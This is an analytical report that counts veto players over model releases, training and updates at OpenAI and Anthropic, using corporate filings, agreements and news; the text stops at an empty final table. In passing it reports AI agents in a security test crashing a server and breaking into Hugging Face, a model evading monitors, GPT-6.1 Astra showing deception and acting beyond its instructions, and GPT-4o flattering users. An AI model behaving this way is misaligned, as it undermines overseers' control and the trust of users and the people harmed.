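In an invented company, the chief executive wants to release a model. The release needs consent from a safety committee and from the two seven-member boards described above, which share six directors. The chief executive is one of the six and can replace the committee's members, but cannot remove the other directors.

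| Figure | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formal count | 3 bodies | The charter requires the consent of both boards, and the safety policy requires the committee's |
| Effective count | 1 body | The chief executive can replace the committee, and the same six people form a majority of each board |
| Smallest sufficient group | 4 people | The chief executive and three other shared directors are a majority of both boards |

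The formal count is the number of veto players the company could truthfully advertise. The effective count is the number of separate obstacles the chief executive faces, and the size of the smallest sufficient group is the number of people who have to agree. The group size is needed because an effective count of one could mean either a single regulator or a board on which eight people must vote yes. Where a veto is conditional or unknown, the analyst should give a range and state the condition.

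The weights needed to combine vetoes into a single score are hard to justify, though a score would make developers easier to rank. If a real veto earns one point and a conditional veto half a point, a company with one real veto scores the same as a company with two conditional vetoes. But if neither condition holds on the day of a release, nobody at the second company can block it.

Political scientists have had this problem when scoring countries. One index gives half a point each to constitutional courts, strong presidents and direct democracy, a weighting that Jahn considers very arbitrary. Ganghof criticises another that gives double weight to strong federalism and strong second chambers. That choice raised the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best supported its creators' argument. Second chambers also often represent the states, so an index that adds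 them to federalism may count the same check twice. Merkel warns that merely adding up players "can lead to arbitrary solutions".

A single score for a company would also have to combine vetoes over different decisions. Three vetoes over public release could offset having none over internal deployment, even though they do nothing to restrain it. A company that needed three bodies' consent to switch off a dangerous model might score higher because of that requirement, even though it would delay the shutdown. Readers who need a ranking can weight the separate figures for each decision, but they couldn't recover those figures if given only the ranking.

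### Ganghof's criticism and the replies to it

In a 2003 review, Ganghof raises doubts about any count that depends on what the players want. He distinguishes the outcomes people want from the decisions they favour. Two directors may both want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about a release because only one trusts the safeguards. A veto-player analysis requires knowing which decision each director favours, and Ganghof considers this "virtually impossible" to measure.

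Beliefs about which decision is best can also change suddenly. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts too, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof attributes this to finance ministers changing their minds about what tax rates would achieve. If he is right, a party's earlier position would have been a poor guide to whether it would block the cuts. A rival's new model or a serious accident could change directors' minds just as quickly.

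Ganghof also doubts that the statistical evidence tests the theory. Tsebelis found that governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer labour laws, but the result was not statistically significant without four exceptional governments. Ganghof argues that if the test had failed, scholars would probably have blamed the crude measure of party positions and kept the theory.

A related difficulty in identifying veto players is that an opposition party may reject an improvement on the status quo to deny the government a success. Ganghof describes how much improvement a player requires with a sacrifice ratio, which is the furthest the player will let the outcome be from its ideal point, divided by the distance from its ideal point to the status quo. Tsebelis assumes that players accept any improvement, however small, so his players have a ratio of one.

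In the testing example, the status quo is two weeks and the safety committee wants nine, a distance of seven. With a ratio of one, the committee accepts the chief executive's offer of four weeks. With a ratio of 0.6, it accepts only outcomes within 4.2 weeks of its ideal, so it refuses anything below 4.8 weeks. The chief executive prefers 4.8 weeks to two and has to offer it. The number of vetoes is the same in both cases, but the committee gets more with the lower ratio because it is willing to reject some improvements on the status quo. A safety chief who fears losing their job may have a ratio above one and accept something slightly worse than the status quo.

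Ganghof's objections have several replies. Jahn answers the complaint about fixed positions with an index that tracks them over time, though researchers still can't tell from a manifesto what a party thinks of a particular bill. Henisz avoids circular reasoning by assuming preferences instead of inferring them from the behaviour he wants to explain. His index also has some predictive value. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries) was associated with economic growth 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year faster, depending on the statistical method and other things being equal. But many things affect growth, so this is weak evidence that his assumptions about preferences are right. Ganghof himself proposes that researchers justify each veto player and preference they name, and derive their scoring rules from a stated theory.

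For AI developers, the best reply is to rely on preferences as little as possible. An analyst can work out the formal count and the smallest sufficient group from documents and voting rules, without knowing anyone's preferences. The analyst needs preferences for the effective count only when absorbing a player because of its position. It is safer to do that only if there is a record of how the player voted, and to merge bodies only when they share members or a controller, which outsiders can often check. This will make the count too high when separate people happen to agree. If it is unclear whether a person or body is a veto player, the analyst can give the count with and without it.

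## A worked count for OpenAI

OpenAI had to put much of its structure in writing in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It made about twenty commitments so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not object, and most of these commitments appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). An outsider can therefore count OpenAI's veto players more completely than those of most private companies, although two of the most important documents are still secret.

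### Two boards with almost the same members

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company through a special class of shares. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

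At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company's equity, worth about $130 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The campaign has criticised the restructuring for weakening the nonprofit's control. It points out that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to equity, those other shareholders have 74 per cent of them, so they would need about nine in ten of their votes to remove a director without the Foundation's support. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

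At the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Two boards count as one if the directors they share form a majority of each, so OpenAI counts as having one board, even though an organisation chart makes the Foundation's board look like a separate check on the company's. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on both.

On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. In Tsebelis's terms, this rule is meant to move the directors' ideal points and doesn't add a veto player. It will be hard to enforce, because a director who wants the revenue from a release can argue that it serves the mission, and an outsider can't easily prove otherwise.

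The Foundation also has its own financial reason to favour speed. It will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its 2025 stake implies a company value of $500 billion, so the target is roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias release decisions even if every director ignores the other shareholders.

### From test results to a release

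OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and there appears to be no later published version. It sets out these steps for releasing a frontier model:

1. Staff test the model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group of company leaders.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a "High" or "Critical" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. It can ask for more tests first.
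3. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a second report, on safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. This includes deciding whether to accept any remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee "can review decisions", and the board may reverse them.

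The company's leadership appoints the advisory group's chair, who makes any final decisions for the group, so one person whom the chief executive chose can determine even the group's advice. The group does decide doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. If it decides that a model isn't covered, the other steps don't apply.

Under this document alone, the board committee could only object, because the chief executive doesn't have to wait for its review.

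### Whether the committee must agree

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General gives the committee more power than the framework does. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model is within every risk threshold.

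It is less clear whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent before each release. An ordinary approval right would require it, but "effective" could also describe a right to step in and stop a release. The contract should settle this, and a September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority may help, but OpenAI has published neither. It had to give California's attorney general a copy of the contract, so at least that office should know the answer.

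The best evidence about what happens in practice is the May 2026 testimony of the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript. Kolter said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more data "prior to final review", which also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

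This suggests that OpenAI normally brings important models to the committee before releasing them and that the committee's requests have consequences, but it doesn't show that the committee can overcome resistance. In the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't identify the models or say how much management wanted to release them on time. If management didn't push back, it may have had its own doubts.

The committee can halt a release that it knows about. OpenAI probably asks the committee before a release, but no public document shows that OpenAI has to.

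### How independent the committee is

Altman can't remove the committee's power on his own. The Foundation's board, where he has one vote, may be able to, since the agreement with California requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The committee's veto is therefore best scored as conditional. It works if the committee learns of a release in time and the board doesn't overrule it or reduce its powers.

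The chair has the strongest protection. He must be a director of the Foundation and not of the company, so shareholders can't vote him out over a delayed model. He can still attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information its directors regularly get.

The other members are less separate. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter became directors of the company as well as the Foundation. Directors who serve on both boards must have yearly training on their duties to each, but the company's compliance officer helps provide it. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

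Both attorneys general required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director sit only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

His appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board, as described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit). Read strictly, this required someone who was already a director in 2025 to give up a seat on the company's board, so appointing a newcomer wouldn't be enough. But the Foundation now has two directors with no duty to the company's shareholders,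 which was presumably the purpose of the requirement.

Christiano's appointment doesn't change the count, because directors who sit on both boards are still a majority of each. It could matter more if he joined the safety committee. Suppose the committee still has its four original members and needs three votes to approve a release. Kolter needs one ally to block it. If Christiano became a fifth member, approval would still take three votes, so he and Kolter would need one more ally to block a release. If he replaced one of the directors who sit on both boards, he and Kolter could block a release by themselves.

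### What the attorneys general can do

The attorneys general have good access to information. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a significant reduction in its own rights over the company. The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense.

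The attorneys general can also go to court. Under the agreement with California, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could intervene if the committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

None of these powers is a veto over a model. The 21-day notice applies to changes in the corporation, not to training runs or releases, and even those changes don't require consent. If both offices do nothing, a release goes ahead. To stop it, an attorney general would have to learn about the danger, bring a case and persuade a judge that OpenAI had broken the agreement or that its directors had neglected their duties. An honest disagreement about how risky the model was might not be enough.

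California's attorney general has a veto over ending the agreement, because neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. Altman and the directors could not withdraw the committee's approval right on their own, the way a company can rewrite its own safety policy.

### A critic's assessment

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It judged that OpenAI had complied with five, and presumed that it had complied with another eight because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found three cases of potential noncompliance, one of partial compliance and one that was uncertain. The other two commitments were not yet due. The lawyers and advocates behind the assessment oppose the restructuring, yet they found no definite breach of any commitment that matters for the count.

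The committee's approval right is among the eight they presumed OpenAI had honoured. They noted that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in force, so a count of veto players has to treat "presumed compliant" as "unknown".

The campaign's most serious concern is whether the committee knows enough to use its power. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have staff of their own. The company must provide the Foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs, but the details are secret, so the committee may well have help that outsiders don't know about. If it doesn't, it depends on reports from the people whose work it is supposed to check, including the safety specialists whose reorganisation OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about in August.

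The campaign cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of the problem. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. A veto over release would not have helped anyway, because these decisions concerned internal tests of unreleased models.

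OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack. Christiano's appointment also dealt with one of the campaign's complaints, that the Foundation had not yet named a second separate director. It is unclear whether OpenAI has responded to the other complaints.

### The training pause in August 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development because of safety concerns.

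Harrison Dupré (2026) described the halt as indefinite in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* and quoted Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". According to Not For Private Gain, the largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

OpenAI's announcement attributes the pause only to "we". Altman may have ordered it, or research leaders may have acted under authority he had given them. The committee may have demanded it, which would be the best evidence so far of a veto over training. The public record doesn't show which of these happened.

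The Preparedness Framework doesn't settle the matter either. Fortune connects the pause to the framework's rule about halting development at the Critical level. But OpenAI reached its preliminary finding about Astra only on 6 August, the night before announcing it. OpenAI later wrote only that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident, which became public in July. If the pause began in July, the finding about Astra can't have triggered it.

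OpenAI also continued some Astra training that met its new security requirements and paused the rest. A body with a veto might have accepted this or insisted on a complete halt. Instead, the people who wanted to develop the model also seem to have decided how much of the work had to stop.

The rule about halting development is also hard to enforce from outside. Not For Private Gain notes that it doesn't appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI can be fined for violating in California. The framework doesn't require anyone's approval before a large training run starts. The committee oversees "model development", so its secret contract could give it a say over training, but the only specific halt mentioned in the agreement with California is a halt to a release.

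The August announcement did give staff a new way to stop work. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes stopping the default, at least on paper, and lets staff act without waiting for the chief executive. But OpenAI didn't say who can approve a restart. If a research manager can restart the work immediately, the pause gives people time to look at the problem but doesn't give the safety team a veto.

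### One Astra released and another withheld

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has much stronger protections against misuse and behaves better than its predecessor. It also acknowledges that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to. A committee could reasonably have approved the release or asked for more time. The overview doesn't name the person who made the decision or mention any decision by the committee.

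OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, because it hadn't yet specified the necessary safeguards. In Not For Private Gain's view, OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them. The safeguards may still have been good, but the committee and the public had no standard agreed in advance for judging them.

On 28 September, by contrast, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company had expected the model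 to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

This decision was costly and the model was almost ready, so it is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a release at OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence about who can stop one. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model but doesn't identify who made that choice. Jain explained the decision, but she may not have made it.

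There are at least three possibilities:

- Altman decided not to release the model after hearing the test results. In that case nobody vetoed anything.
- Jain made the decision as Altman's delegate, which the framework allows. She could then have stopped the release on her own, but only as long as Altman let her keep that authority.
- The committee refused its approval, or management expected it to refuse and gave up. Then the committee acted as a veto player, even if it never held a vote.

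The framework has no threshold for deception as such, so its thresholds may have permitted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee could still have halted the model, because California and Delaware gave it the power to do so even when the thresholds would permit release. If OpenAI published the committee's recommendation and the date of its review, outsiders could tell whether the committee had used that power.

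### Changes to an existing model

The framework covers a change to a model only if the change is large enough, such as publishing the model's weights, letting customers retrain it, adding significant new features, or updating it in a way that unexpectedly makes it much more capable. Retrained or compressed versions of a model below the High threshold usually need no extra safeguards. OpenAI can therefore change a model's instructions or personality without going through the five steps, as long as the earlier safety reports still apply.

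Such changes can still matter. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it released the update because users in its trials liked it. The testers had no veto, so OpenAI could release the update despite their concerns.

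The board committee might have a say over a change that clearly affected safety, such as removing a safeguard against helping with biological weapons. That depends on how its contract defines "safety and security", and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the definition. No published rule requires anyone except management to agree to ordinary updates.

### The count

The table assumes that Altman is the person who wants to go ahead, so he appears in the smallest sufficient group but not in the formal or effective count. As a scoring choice, it includes the committee's approval right only where the agreement with California specifically mentions the decision. It also assumes that the committee has four members, as it did in 2024.

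The table covers only OpenAI's own bodies. The possible federal veto would add zero or one to the effective count for public release. The workforce, which helped to restore Altman in 2023, still has a separate, conditional veto over all three decisions.

| Decision | Formal count | Effective count | Smallest sufficient group | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | 0 | 0 | 1 person: Altman | The committee's secret contract doesn't cover training. If it does, the formal count is 1 and the group could be 4 people |
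| Altering a model | 0 | 0 | 1 person: Altman or a delegate | The change is too small to need a new safety review. If it isn't, the figures for public release may apply |
| Public release | 1: the committee | 0 or 1 | 1 person if the committee can only object, or 4 if it must approve: Altman and three of its members | "Effective approval right" means that OpenAI must wait for the committee's consent. If it doesn't, the formal count is 0 |

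## A worked count for Anthropic

Anthropic kept much of its governance private until it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out which shareholders can vote on what. The initial public offering (IPO) closed on 20 November, and Anthropic (2026) put its size at 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. An outsider can now trace who chooses the directors almost seat by seat. But as Stokel-Walker notes, the prospectus doesn't make it immediately clear who must agree before the company releases a model.

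### Five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors | Anyone else's choice for those four seats |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | Any general resolution, and anyone else's choice for the other three seats |
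| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | One of the trust's appointments or removals, if a board committee refers it to them |
| A | The public | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Nothing, as long as most of the co-founders agree |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Nothing |

These votes affect models only through the directors. Shareholders could pass a resolution against a release, but under Delaware law the directors manage the business, so the resolution would normally be only advisory.

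Large investors can have no votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4 per cent. Both have non-voting Class N shares, so any leverage they have comes from their contracts to supply computing and money.

### The founders' share

The Class F share belongs to a company whose seven members are all Anthropic co-founders. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. Any four of the seven form a majority and can decide a general vote, including who fills three of the board's seats. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1 per cent.

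If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes follow the Class A votes, so the public decides. When all seven vote yes or no, one side always has at least four votes, but there could be no majority if someone abstained or left, or if a seat had several candidates. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the group leaves out Mann, whom Anthropic still considers a co-founder. Including him as an eighth member would have made a four–four split possible.

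The founders can choose to give up their control ten years after the IPO, and they lose it automatically once fewer than three of them remain (凤凰网, *Anthropic上市在即*, 2026, a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report). Once the founders' control ends, the board would divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. On a seven-member board, no group would have more than three seats, so winning a majority through elections would take at least two rounds.

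### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose most of its directors. It is a "purpose trust", which means that the trustees manage it for a stated purpose rather than for particular people. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, the trust chose one of five directors and was due to choose three later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven.

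The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October 2026. Neil Shah, a global health specialist, was the chair. The other trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Stubbs had just joined (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

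Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to fill the board and block important decisions. The trust's formal rules also appear to make it independent of management. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and only have to notify a board committee in advance. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangements to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in its success. But the founders helped choose the initial trustees, and Kevin Frazier, the law programme director, told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

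The trust would also be hard to abolish. Once the founders' control has ended, the trust continues until 85 per cent of the ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until the trustees decide to give up their role and the board approves. If the 85 per cent refers to votes, holders of just over 15 per cent could keep the trust in place. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), the charter before the IPO gave the other shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The trustees could therefore veto one way of ending their power, though their private trust agreement may contain another way.

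The trustees have no such veto over a model. According to the registration statement, as Popular AI explains, they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so they have to work through advice and their choice of directors. To stop a release that the chief executive and the board both support, three trustees (a majority whether four or five are serving) would have to replace some of the directors. Four directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. This would require seven people to agree, and the model could easily be released before they finished.

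The trustees would also have to know about the release. The pre-IPO charter required Anthropic to notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. loops presumes that the notice was meant to let the trust's directors step in. But a rule about transfers wouldn't necessarily cover offering a model as an online service, because the company keeps the weights.

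Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A former central banker may be very good at spotting a conflict of interest and still depend on Anthropic's staff to explain whether a model is dangerous.

### The seat that founders and employees can contest

The trust's choice is restricted for one of its four seats, held by a "designated" director. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees.

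Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to put independent directors in charge of nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to give her the seat. The trust's power over the board therefore let a founder join the committee that can contest the trust's choices.

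In terms of winning groups, the trust needs either the committee or the employees to agree before it can change the designated seat. The committee and the employees can block the trust only if both refuse. The trust can act alone on only three of the seven seats. The founders elect another three, so the designated director can have the deciding vote.

Suppose the founders' three directors and the designated director vote to release a model, and the trust's other three directors vote against. The trustees try to replace the designated director with someone more cautious, but the committee refuses and the employees back the committee, so the four–three majority for release stands. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders, with the employees, can overrule the trust, and in this example he is right. But if the designated director had sided with the trust, the release would have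 lost four–three, and the founders and employees would have had no obvious way to remove that director.

It is hard to predict how the employees would vote. Many own shares, so they may want the revenue from a release, and management decides their pay and promotion. But many joined because of the company's emphasis on safety. Class E excludes the co-founders, so they at least cannot vote directly.

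The summary of TechCrunch's report compares this with OpenAI in 2023, when employees helped to bring Sam Altman back, and suggests that Anthropic has made such power official. Anthropic's version is much narrower, because it covers one seat and applies only when the committee refers a decision. It may also last longer, because employees can still vote after AI has taken over much of their work, when a threat to stop working would have lost its force.

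The trust may be able to get around the committee, because boards usually appoint their own committees by majority vote. Unless Anthropic's rules protect Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee, four united trust-elected directors could replace her before a dispute began. They would need all four votes, so one empty seat among them would prevent it.

### What an empty seat does

In May 2026 Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned from the board. loops describes the six directors who remained in early October. The ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and former White House official Chris Liddell, whose place loops inferred by elimination.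 The trust's four-to-three majority had become a three-to-three tie.

Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. This gave Dario Amodei two votes whenever the board split evenly. The table shows what each side could do if its members voted together and everyone attended.

| Board | Can the trust's directors pass a motion? | Can they block one? | Can the other three pass a motion? |
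|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | Yes, by 4 to 3 | Yes | No |
| One trust seat empty, no tie-break | No | Yes | No |
| One trust seat empty, chief executive breaks ties | No | No | Yes |

With the seat empty, the trust's directors could no longer pass a motion without help. They also lost their power to block, because the tie-break let the three directors the trust had not chosen pass any ordinary motion over their objections. Amodei needed three colleagues to win a vote of the full board, but only two on the smaller one.

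A full board could have dismissed Amodei by four votes to three. With one seat empty, the vote could be tied at three to three. The tie-break probably would not apply, since he would have a conflict of interest, so the motion would fail. If he had to leave the meeting, though, three of the five remaining directors would normally be a majority.

This example assumes that directors vote with whoever elected them, but they don't have to. Razavi represented investors before the IPO and had no obligation to support the Amodeis. The founders' majority now fills her seat and two others, so the directors outside the trust's control have more reason to vote together than they did in October. The example is therefore more relevant to the new structure than to the one it came from, if the tie-break still exists.

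How much of the problem remains depends on the empty seat and the tie-break. The seat was still vacant in late October, at least five months after Kreps resigned, and it is unclear whether the trust has filled it since. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the IPO closed, and the new charter may have kept or dropped the tie-break. Until both questions are answered, the trust's majority is best scored as conditional on a full board.

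The trust may be to blame for the delay, because it was responsible for choosing a replacement. But if the empty seat is the designated one, the committee and the employees could now stop the trust from filling it. They could keep the board tied without electing anyone, and a tie-break would give the founders' three directors control.

A small change in the charter's wording can matter a lot. Under a clause in an earlier version, removed by October, certain decisions listed in a secret agreement could require the approval of either the investors' director or 61 per cent of all directors. The trust's directors would have been one vote short even with a full board, since four of seven is 57 per cent.

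### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, is the natural place to look for a veto over a release. Under the 2025 version, staff fully tested a new model if it was notably more capable than its predecessor, or if six months of improvements had built up since the last full assessment. They wrote a report on the model's capabilities and, if it needed stronger protections, another on its safeguards. Anthropic then sought comments from inside and outside the company.

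If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided to go ahead, they had to share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the trust before doing so. This gave both bodies the information in time to act on it, but the company didn't need either to agree.

Amodei seems to have needed only the officer's agreement. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders who own the Class F company. A chief executive would find it harder to push out a co-founder than an ordinary safety manager, particularly one with a vote on three of the board's seats. But Kaplan also has a large stake in the company's success and has worked with Amodei for years, so the two may rarely disagree. The prospectus can show that Kaplan has a vote on directors, but not whether Amodei would accept his refusal.

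The February 2026 version of the policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally and relies more on regular published risk reports. If it kept the 2025 division of roles, the officer still has a veto on paper. That veto is best scored as conditional, because it depends on Amodei leaving the officer in place and on the company keeping the rule.

Changing the policy involves a different count. In the 2025 version, the chief executive and the officer proposed changes, and the board had to approve them after consulting the trust. The board therefore had a formal veto over loosening the rules, but not over a release under them. If Anthropic followed that procedure in February, a majority of directors agreed to remove the promise to pause.

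The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both, so neither owes his seat to Amodei. If a release needed majority approval from the committee, either member could block it. That would be a stronger check than anything in the 2025 policy. OpenAI's agreement with California gives its own safety committee the right to halt releases, but Anthropic appears to have made no such public commitment. Frazier said he hadn't seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board, so the committee should probably be scored as "unknown".

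A board majority can give the chief executive orders even without a mandate. If four directors learned from the reports of a dangerous release, they could tell Amodei to stop and dismiss him if he refused. This is only a right to intervene, and it requires a majority, so the trust's directors can't use it alone while one of their seats is empty.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows why it helps to know who was asked. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. This meant the company could not sell its most capable model to most of its customers.

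The trustees may have influenced that decision, but they had no formal power to make it. If they only advised Amodei to limit access and he agreed, they were not veto players. If he wanted a general release and gave way because they threatened to replace directors, their power over the board worked as a veto over the release. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know what management first proposed and when the trustees saw the test results.

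Smaller changes to Claude get less scrutiny. As Popular AI points out, trustees don't approve individual refusals, adjustments to content filters or restrictions on access for developers. Executives and staff decide how to train and moderate Claude, and a change goes through the full assessment only if it makes the model much more capable or an assessment is already due. A new instruction could make Claude less cautious without making it more capable, so it might not trigger the full assessment.

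### The training delay in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The announcement does not make clear who made the decision, and no published account shows that the board or the trust demanded the delay, or that anyone who wanted to start on time was overruled.

The announcement was somewhat surprising after the October filing, from which Mowshowitz had concluded that Anthropic would host outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. He also described the core of the business plan as using AI to improve AI, and noted the company's warning that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. Its leaders may have changed their minds, or they may have thought a six-week delay would not matter much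 to the competition.

The delay came ten days after the IPO closed, so the new public shareholders bore part of the cost without a vote on it. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, most of them for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the twelve months after September. That is about $8 billion every six weeks. The delay should cost much less, because Anthropic can use the same computers to serve customers and run smaller research projects. Investors who object would struggle to win in court, since the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against its public purpose.

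The end of the delay may be more useful for counting veto players than its beginning. Waiting is now the status quo, and someone has to decide to start training in January. If Amodei can do that alone, the delay was a choice he could reverse at any time. If the safety and risk committee has to confirm that security has improved enough, it has a veto over the restart. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing who approves the run and what conditions the run has to meet.

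### The count

The table follows the same rules as the OpenAI table, so the formal and effective counts leave out Amodei's own consent, the possible federal veto and the workforce's conditional veto.

The table leaves out the trust because none of these decisions requires its agreement. It also leaves out the board's general power to overrule the chief executive, because a decision can go ahead without waiting for the board to use that power. The scoring assumes that the officer's role in the 2025 policy still applies.

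| Decision | Formal count | Effective count | Smallest sufficient group | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
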